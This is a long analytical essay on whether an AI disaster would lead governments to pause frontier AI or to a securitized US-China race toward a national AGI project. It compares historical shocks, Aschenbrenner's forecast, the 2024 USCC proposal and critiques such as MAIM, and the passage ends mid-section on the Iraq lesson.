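# Would an AI disaster bring a pause or a militarized national race?

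## The possible outcomes, and what earlier shocks led to

Many people expect governments to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) only after it causes a catastrophe, but they disagree about what governments would do then. Some expect a halt to the most dangerous work, or strict limits on it, as supposedly happened to nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Others expect a response closer to America's after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with security agencies taking charge and the race with China speeding up.

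Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which the leading companies are trying to build. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at such work. An AI disaster is an event in which AI causes, or people believe it has caused, large-scale deaths or damage, short of human extinction. The definition includes belief because governments act on what they think happened, often years before investigators finish. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, also short of extinction, that could move people to act against greater dangers. It may be much smaller than a disaster and may kill nobody. A disaster or a warning shot could open a policy window, a short period in which measures that had been politically impossible can pass.

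A pause is a binding rule that stops or limits the development of more capable AI, in one country or by agreement among several. A company's voluntary promise does not qualify. A pause also would not undo what already exists. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall it.

A securitized race is AI development that a state's security agencies drive or direct in order to stay ahead of a rival state. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has broad applications and is not a single weapon system. They often call it a technology race, which could include an arms race in military AI. A securitized race might culminate in a national AGI project, an effort to build AGI that a government leads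 or directs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects such a project and calls it "The Project".

### Whose survival is at stake

Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival, so that emergency measures outside normal politics seem justified. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde treated security as something people bring about by speaking, much as a couple marry by saying "I do".

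Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the steps of securitization. A securitizing actor, usually someone in authority, declares that something faces an existential threat. The threatened thing, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the planet's climate. The actor then proposes extraordinary measures, and an audience, either the public or an elite, has to accept both the threat and the remedy. Until the audience accepts both, the attempt is only a "securitizing move". The number of deaths is a poor guide to the response. Traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have used terrorism, not traffic, to justify mass surveillance and war.

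*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, credits the theory with explaining why AI reached the security agenda but finds that it offers limited insight into how governments then act on the threat. A moratorium and a crash program are both emergency measures that set normal politics aside, and a leader could announce either in much the same speech. They differ in whose survival the leader invokes. A leader who sees a danger to the nation from a rival that may develop the technology first would call for speed, while one who sees a danger to humanity from the technology itself would call for restraint and need the rival's consent.

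Buzan and Wæver's school had mostly studied a middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups form friendships and enmities. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), they introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for security appeals made above that level. The broadest of these appeals aim to protect all of humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, built a framework for security policy on this broadest form in *Existential Security* (2020). He warned that framing threats to humankind as national security issues could make them worse.

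In his doctoral dissertation, Sears examined why states so often fail to act against such threats. Its abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He argued that no world body has the authority to speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each power, a story about saving humanity competes with one about saving the nation. Three conditions decide which prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each story are, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger. He studied three cases: the control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014.

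These three cases cannot clearly show that rivalry caused the failures, because the great powers were rivals to some degree in all of them. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed, but they find the existing explanations ad hoc. Their own explanation centers on time, since talk of an existential threat implies that humanity's future may be finite. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise doubts about whether success would be welcome, asking if such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

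People already tell both stories about AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzed twenty-five statements from government agencies, technical bodies and the media. It found two kinds of language, one about concrete adversaries and extraordinary measures, and the other about risks to be prevented through ordinary regulation. It also found a tension between framing AI in national terms and framing it as a danger to everyone.

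### Four outcomes

A pause and a securitized race are not the only possible outcomes. A government could restrict what companies may build or sell while its armed forces and intelligence agencies continue their own AI work, or even accelerate it. From outside, this combination of civilian limits and military expansion would be easy to mistake for a pause, because the part of the technology that the public sees would slow down. To count as a pause, the limits must bind the state as well. There could also be no lasting change. Legislators would hold hearings, a commission would report, the policy window would close, and a few years later developers would work under much the same rules as before.

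Five earlier shocks illustrate these categories. They are not a random sample, and their causes range from a deliberate bombing to a stuck valve, so counting how many ended each way would prove little. They are more useful for showing what governments restricted, what they expanded, and how much those choices depended on finding someone to blame.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on August 6, 1945, and bombed Nagasaki three days later. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), this shock and the recent experience of a terrible war led people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which drew heavily on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It concluded that inspections would not be enough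 and proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. Under this plan, the United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. Violators would face certain punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had given up much. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months. His proposal also kept the veto. On December 31 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were taken as a veto, and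 the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

Both sides kept building nuclear weapons while they negotiated. The Department of Energy (1993) put the American stockpile at 9 warheads in 1946 and 170 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in fiscal 1967, according to the Department of Energy (2024).

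Historians differ over how near the world came to a deal. The Department of Energy's history holds that the Soviet Union never meant to negotiate seriously. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), an account from the Los Alamos laboratory, says the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and hostile only to Baruch's revision. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined. By mid-1946, they argue, the Americans had lost whatever hope they had, and both sides kept talking for propaganda. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that builds on Sears, emphasizes timing. When the bomb was new, Truman was only half persuaded that it threatened everyone, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely recognized, armies and alliances had formed around the weapon, which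 made it hard to remove.

The US government did impose restrictions, but on others. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave a new civilian commission a monopoly over fissile material in the United States and kept atomic information strictly secret, even from Britain, which had helped build the bomb during the war. The idea of international control survives mainly in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects and regulates but owns none of the mines or plants that the authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled.

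### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments, and about half of one reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the roughly two million people nearby received, on average, a smaller radiation dose than a chest X-ray gives. The NRC nonetheless issued no new operating licenses for almost a year, then imposed new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency planning. The plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed shut until 1985.

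The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that one accident can halt a technology than its reputation suggests. Orders for American reactors had collapsed before it happened. Utilities ordered about forty in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs climbed, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The accident probably helped to keep new orders at zero for decades, and it made plants under construction slower and more expensive to finish. Even so, utilities completed many of them, and the number of operable American reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

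Military nuclear programs did not slow. Ten days after the accident, the Navy launched the USS *Ohio*, a reactor-driven submarine designed to carry nuclear missiles. President Carter approved development of the MX missile in June, and in December NATO decided to place 572 new nuclear missiles in western Europe. Nuclear technology in 1979 therefore fits the pattern in which civilian uses are limited while military uses expand. But the military expansion was a response to the Soviet Union, not to the accident, and officials had little reason to connect a valve failure at a Pennsylvania power plant with the balance of missiles.

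### September 11, 2001

Al-Qaeda's hijackers killed 2,977 people on September 11, 2001. Aviation regulators closed American airspace that morning and began letting airliners fly again on September 13, so the pause on the technology used in the attacks lasted about two days. Congress then tightened the rules for flying and in November created the Transportation Security Administration, which took over passenger screening the following year.

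The larger changes were in the powers of the state. Within a week, Congress passed and President Bush signed an authorization to use military force against those responsible and anyone who had harbored them. Only one member of the House and no senators voted against it. The Patriot Act became law on October 26, forty-five days after the attacks, having passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. It widened the government's authority to conduct surveillance, obtain business records and share intelligence with criminal investigators. A law of November 2002 created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined all or part of twenty-two agencies, and in 2004 Congress added a director of national intelligence. Federal spending on national defense doubled, from about $305 billion in fiscal 2001 to $616 billion in 2008, and much of the increase went to the wars in Afghanistan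 and Iraq.

Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006. The force authorization was still in effect two decades after the attacks. The enemy was a network sheltered by a government, and no great power backed the attack. A securitized response on this scale needed an identifiable enemy, but that enemy didn't have to be as strong as the United States.

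### The anthrax letters

One week after the September 11 attacks, someone began mailing anthrax spores to news organizations, and later to two senators. The letters killed five people and made seventeen others ill. They were written to look as if they came from an Islamist terrorist, and Americans interpreted them in light of the attacks.

In August 2008 the Justice Department and the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sole culprit in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Ivins had killed himself days earlier, so the case never went to trial, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacks came from inside the country's own biodefense program.

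That system had grown enormously in the meantime. Biodefense research funding at the National Institutes of Health rose from around $50 million in fiscal 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by the middle of the decade. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and drugs. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the number of laboratories at the highest containment level had increased from five before the attacks to fifteen, including at least one still being planned, and that no federal agency was responsible for tracking how many high-containment laboratories there were in total. More people were therefore working with agents such as anthrax.

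The government also tightened controls. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register dangerous agents and barred certain people from handling them, and a 2010 presidential order called for closer vetting of staff. These rules restricted access to the work but did not limit how much of it was done. The accusation against Ivins came seven years after the attacks, when budgets, buildings and careers already depended on the first interpretation of them, and it did not reverse the expansion.

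### Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic brought the widest emergency restrictions of the five. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments closed borders, businesses and schools, and at the peak in spring 2020 the closures kept about 1.5 billion students at home. For a time, what was to be protected was something like humanity as a whole, but states still protected their own populations first and competed for masks and vaccines.

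The US government ran a crash vaccine program alongside the restrictions. Through Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020, the health and defense departments committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines. Regulators authorized the first two that December. An emergency can therefore lead governments to halt some activities while speeding up others.

Most pandemic restrictions on daily life had ended by 2023. The Biden administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress did not grant it. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had announced its withdrawal from the organization.

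After COVID-19, US limits on risky research came late and were tied to China. In December 2022, Congress barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens in China and other "countries of concern". In May 2025, five years after the outbreak, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or harmful, until officials wrote a new policy. Suspicion that the virus came from a laboratory in China, a US rival, was a major reason for the order. The origin of the virus remains unsettled. WHO's expert group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned toward a spillover from animals, but that China had not supplied the data needed to rule out a laboratory accident.

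| Shock | What governments restricted | What governments expanded | Culprit identified? | Did a rival state matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan, 1945–46 | Private ownership of fissile material; access to atomic information | American and Soviet weapons programs | Yes; the United States had used the bomb openly | Yes, decisively |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Reactor licensing and operation | Safety regulation; military programs grew for separate reasons | Yes: equipment failure and operator error | Not in the civilian response; yes in military programs |
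| September 11, 2001 | Air travel, briefly; privacy and other civil liberties | Surveillance, security agencies, defense spending, use of force | Yes, within days | No great-power rival; a hostile government sheltered al-Qaeda |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Access to dangerous agents | Biodefense research, laboratories and drug stockpiles | Only in 2008, and never tested in court | No state proved responsible; fear of foreign attack drove spending |
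| Covid-19, from 2020 | Movement, schooling and business, temporarily; some pathogen research, years later | Vaccine development, emergency spending and public health powers | No; the origin is unsettled | Yes: suspicion of China shaped research limits and hindered cooperation |

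## The forecast and the proposal of a national AGI project

The best-known forecast of a securitized race does not depend on a disaster. In *The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress recommended starting one. The government could ignore that recommendation and still drift into the arrangement Aschenbrenner described.

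### From alarm to a government project

Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents to start widely automating software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028. Each leap in capability would persuade more scientists, executives and officials, until most of them agreed that AGI was close and that superintelligence would soon follow. He also expected the first terrifying demonstrations during this period, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own. He assumed that China would infiltrate the American labs, and thought that discovering this was fairly likely to help push the government to act. The mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027, and the project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028.

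The national AGI project that Aschenbrenner forecasts could begin without a deadly disaster. He compares the coming moment to early 2020 rather than to September 11. In early 2020, American officials went within weeks from playing down Covid-19 to shutting down the country, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars before most of the deaths had occurred. He also compares it to the Manhattan Project, which began slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and a full-scale effort started only in December 1941. Roosevelt had approved an expanded program that October, two months before Pearl Harbor, because he feared a German bomb while much of the world was already at war.

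Aschenbrenner doubts that the government would literally nationalize the labs. He expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Private companies would later develop most civilian uses, as Boeing used its experience building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

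He expects a government project partly because of the chain of command. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, he argues, no chief executive should control it, because that person could overthrow the government. Courts, constitutions and the habits of military obedience have been tested for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thinks security is also a nearly sufficient reason by itself. A startup cannot keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service, so the researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring, and the data centers would need physical protection.

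He combines racing with restraint in his arguments about safety and international stability. Competing companies might all rush ahead for fear of each other, he argues, whereas a single project with a secure lead could give up some of it, for instance by delaying a training run for three months. The United States would then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own. Under this plan, the United States would choose how much to restrain itself and would impose lasting limits on everyone else. The Soviet Union rejected a fairly similar arrangement in 1946.

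Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, not normative, but he also advocates the project, calling it the only sane option. His forecast depends on his case for the project, because he assumes that officials who come to share his beliefs about superintelligence will also share his conclusions. As evidence he mentions that most of his friends in San Francisco agreed once they had considered the idea. That is weak evidence about officials in Washington, who could accept the danger and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, regulate it or negotiate over it.

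### The Commission's proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, reports every year on how trade with China affects national security. On November 19, 2024, it recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and this one is first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All twelve commissioners, who were appointed by both parties, voted to approve the report.

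The proposal, from the USCC chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is short and has two specific parts. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and money to pay for them. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. Under the defense priority system, suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a chipmaker would have to serve the project before its commercial customers. Ownership of the companies would not change. The proposal is close in form to what Aschenbrenner had predicted.

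The evidence in the chapter concerns China's ambitions in AI generally. In 2017 China's government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate the chapter cites, state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. In October 2023 Chinese departments set a target of raising national computing power by about half by 2025. According to the same chapter, however, the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models, and China, working alone with existing technology, was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips. This evidence could justify protecting an American lead, but it does not establish that China was trying to build AGI or that the United States needed a crash program to build it first.

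The Commission also did not point to any accident or attack. It based its case on competition with China, at a time when AI had caused nothing resembling a disaster. Part of the American establishment was therefore ready for a race before any disaster, and its members would already have a plan if one happened. In an interview with Axios (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies. When asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. This did not address the danger, because who owns a system matters only if somebody controls it. He did acknowledge risks "along the way". The Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, was more worried that the country would be complacent while China surged ahead.

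### Is China racing?

The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the Commission's report on the day it appeared. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he counted only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, only somewhat above an ordinary market forecast for the country, and Lovely took this as a sign of normal industrial ambition. He argued that the Commission would have printed good evidence that China was pursuing AGI if it had any, but he did not rule out that China was doing so.

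Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. It turned out that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens, but by then the claim had helped justify a large buildup.

Kuiken answered in the Axios interview that the United States should always expect to be surprised by how advanced China is and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that it has fallen behind. He was speaking in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors and officials with a cheap and capable model. His warning about relying on intelligence reports is reasonable, but it is an awkward basis for policy because no evidence of Chinese restraint could ever count against it. DeepSeek's success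 also showed that Chinese engineers were capable, but it was not evidence of what the Chinese government had decided to do.

In a reply to Lovely, the pseudonymous writer Gwern raises a harder problem for those who want to race. Gwern cites the physicist Steve Hsu, long a believer in China's technological rise, who returned from meetings there and reported that he had found no Chinese Manhattan Project, only quiet confidence that China could catch up later. If he is right, an American project might well win and thereby show Beijing that AGI was possible and urgent. Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of perhaps a year, other than attack Chinese laboratories or simply grow richer until China had AGI too. Aschenbrenner would use the lead to improve safety and set up a nonproliferation regime, but he says little about how to make a nuclear-armed China join it.

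### Would a rival let the project finish?

The most prominent strategic critique is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agree with the Commission that superintelligence is a matter of national security, but they reject its proposed project because they expect China to stop it. They imagine the government steering chips into a compound in the American desert, staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could see the compound and missiles could reach it. China would have reason to act because a superintelligence under American control would put it at America's mercy, and because the United States might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.

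Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to corrupt a model while it trains. If that failed, it could openly attack a data center's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the center itself. They argue that burying the computers would not help, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike in the meantime. States that understood this would not try for a monopoly, and superintelligence would arrive later. This delay would not amount to a pause, because it would come from fear rather than from a binding rule. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that nobody could verify compliance.

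*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence stays stable only while states can see their rivals' projects and are able to sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they may not hold later. A rival would also have to recognize when a project becomes dangerous. That is harder than recognizing the launch of a nuclear weapon, because AI projects advance gradually and the most alarming one may look much like a commercial product. Aschenbrenner expects attacks and wants the government to defend the data centers against them, but this answers the objection only if the defense works.

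*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against the race using the assumptions that motivate it. It grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The developer would also run a high risk of losing control of the system, because only very rapid progress could produce so decisive a lead, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would endanger the democracy the project was meant to defend. Secrecy would not remove the threat from rivals, because they would keep pace if their spies got in and have more reason to use force if they didn't.

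Katzke and Futerman say that states deciding whether to race face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. People who favor racing often reply that restraint is impossible because each side would cheat. Katzke and Futerman say this mistakes the situation for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* exceeds one-ninth, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one-half. The more dangerous the race, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will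 hold back, so imperfect inspections could be enough.

Whether governments race or hold back depends on how they value each outcome. A president who valued winning alone above mutual restraint would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational America builds superintelligence despite a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will otherwise build it. Verification would have to bring America's estimate of that risk from China below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that it could, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That distinction looks doubtful when companies develop their most capable general-purpose systems as commercial products. They also concede that more efficient algorithms,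 or training spread across many sites, would make verification harder.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### The forecast in December 2026

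As of December 5, 2026, the United States has no merged AGI project, and Congress has not created the program the Commission wanted. The alarms of 2026 led to restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model and to talks with China, but the labs remain separate, competing companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not failed. It would be hard to prove wrong, because he allows for a project "in some form," which a generous reader could take to include a large enough set of defense contracts. His more specific predictions are a better test, and so far private investors are funding what he expected Congress to fund. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, much of it for data centers, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026).

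One of his supporting assumptions was that open-weight models would trail the leaders by a couple of years, which would make the labs' secrets well worth guarding. But in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best of them, a Chinese model, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The leading labs have stronger unreleased models, but locking down the labs would still gain the United States less time than that assumption implied.

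The federal program that most resembles a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order itself makes the comparison, but the program's purpose is to speed up science. It directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a platform where AI can help form hypotheses and run experiments. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 research projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies only 19, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). The order does not make AGI a goal, merge AI companies or put the government in charge of their models. It does give the government closer ties with those companies and a secure place to work with them, which a later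 administration could use for something more ambitious.

Trump has also named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it cannot by itself compel a company to do anything.

The government's harshest use of its power over a leading lab has pushed the company away. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to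 one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

The dispute only partly fits Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected the labs to join a national effort more or less willingly, and a government trying to pool the country's best AI talent would be unlikely to start by blacklisting a leading developer. But the appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That is close to his view that Washington would not let private executives control a technology it had come to see as a weapon.

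## Whether a disaster would restrain AI or speed it up

Aschenbrenner thought that alarm over AI's growing abilities could produce a government project before any disaster happened. No AI disaster has happened yet, so people who argue about what a disaster itself would do rely on analogies, imagined scenarios and a few exercises.

### A company to blame

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer lc made an early case that a disaster would restrain AI. The post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. It answered a pessimistic argument associated with the writer David Chapman, which held that governments would neglect AI even after a disaster, because they still neglect pandemics after Covid-19 killed millions of people.

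lc thought Covid was the wrong comparison. When people die of a disease that seems natural, the only things to blame are "boring institutional failures". An industrial accident gives the public, the press and politicians a culprit. lc's model was Three Mile Island, which did not conclusively kill anyone but, in lc's telling, led to rules that made new reactors hopelessly expensive. If the media could pin millions of deaths on a lab owned by a company like Google or Facebook, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research and perhaps of much venture capital.

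The analogy overstates the accident's effect, since American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before it. But lc's argument depends mainly on who gets blamed, and the anthrax letters are an opposite case that supports this part of it. Americans first suspected foreign terrorists, and the biodefense laboratories grew, though they later came under suspicion themselves.

In the comments, lc described the kind of disaster this argument depends on. A large technology company sells an AI agent that is middling at war games but cannot do original AI research. Customers install it in household devices, infrastructure and military equipment, and a group of these agents turns on people and kills many of them. The company closes its AI research, politicians compete to denounce it, and Congress creates an oversight body like the Food and Drug Administration. Almost every detail favors restraint,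 because the seller is American, famous and plainly responsible, and no foreign government is involved.

lc did not expect the response to stop at restraint. In the same post, lc predicted that the long-term reaction would look much more like the one to 9/11 than the one to Covid. There would be an equivalent of the Transportation Security Administration and "a war in the wrong country", along with a new homeland security department and far larger budgets and powers for the National Security Agency and the CIA. The disaster that closed the labs would therefore also strengthen the agencies most likely to want AI for themselves. lc does not explain why those agencies would leave the technology alone, and with more money and fewer limits they would be obvious customers for systems that companies could no longer sell to the public.

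Another commenter, TekhneMakre, asked what exactly a government would ban, since AI runs on the same chips as much other computing and researchers can share code instantly. lc replied that American drug regulation slows medical research worldwide, and that AI rules could slow AI research in the same way if the important researchers lived in the United States and Britain. This argument was stronger in 2022, before Chinese open-weight models came close to the best closed ones.

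In another forum discussion, one participant estimated how likely a pause would be if a catastrophe quickly and graphically killed at least a million people in or near the developed world and AI was unambiguously the cause. The participant gave a probability above 75 percent that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would stop for at least a month, and above 50 percent that it would stop for at least a year. The dangerous work meant training and running the largest models, while theoretical research could continue. The other person in the discussion did not expect the labs to stop for even a month.

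The participant agreed that governments and companies would ignore a panel of 200 experts who called for a halt. Fear would have to push leaders toward a simple rule, such as a cap on the size of models. The participant gave probabilities but admitted to knowing too little for them to be meaningful. They also assume that blame is settled, which would require the leaders of the United States, China and any other country with a major lab to each say publicly that an unaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, had caused the deaths. Governments that could agree on that would already be much of the way to agreeing on a halt. The estimate is therefore of little use for predicting how they would respond to a disaster whose cause they dispute.

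### More AI as the cure

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, replied to lc that the post's title was too confident. He thought a warning shot could as plausibly shorten the time until AGI as lengthen it. He was more confident that no single event would make a civilization that was badly failing at the problem start handling it well, and lc agreed. The most helpful warning shot Bensinger could imagine was an accident with a much simpler AI, 20 to 40 years before AGI, that made the subject respectable among technical people and perhaps provided five extra years. He doubted that AGI was still that far off.

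In a similar estimate, a forum user considered a warning shot in 2023, in a world where AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050 and almost certainly end badly. The user gave an 85 percent chance that the event would have no major effect, 12 percent that it would make things a lot worse and 3 percent that it would make them a lot better, but called the numbers very unreliable.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how a disaster could speed up AI development. They believe that a true superintelligence would leave no survivors to learn from it, so any disaster that serves as a warning must come from a weaker system. People could then draw a lesson unrelated to superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the labs might say that the real danger was AI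 in the wrong hands and they had to hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defense. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say the model had been too stupid to notice and needed to be smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be too cynical. They want a halt to superintelligence research, so they have no stake in predicting that a disaster would fail to bring one.

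Some alarming events would make governments want AI more by showing what it can do. If AI wrote software that let one drone defeat ten others running the previous best program, most defense ministries would want the software. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 harmed nobody, but it alarmed the United States, which within a year created a space agency and a military research agency and passed a law to fund scientific education.

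A disaster could also produce a law that looks strict to voters but lets the most dangerous work continue. The commenter burmesetheater argued under lc's post that nuclear power is a poor precedent because the real pressure had been against military uses, which largely escaped serious regulation. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on ordinary people buying graphics chips while many labs carried on toward AGI.

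### The lesson of Iraq

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, draws a different lesson from September 11. He focuses on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a country that had no part in the attacks.

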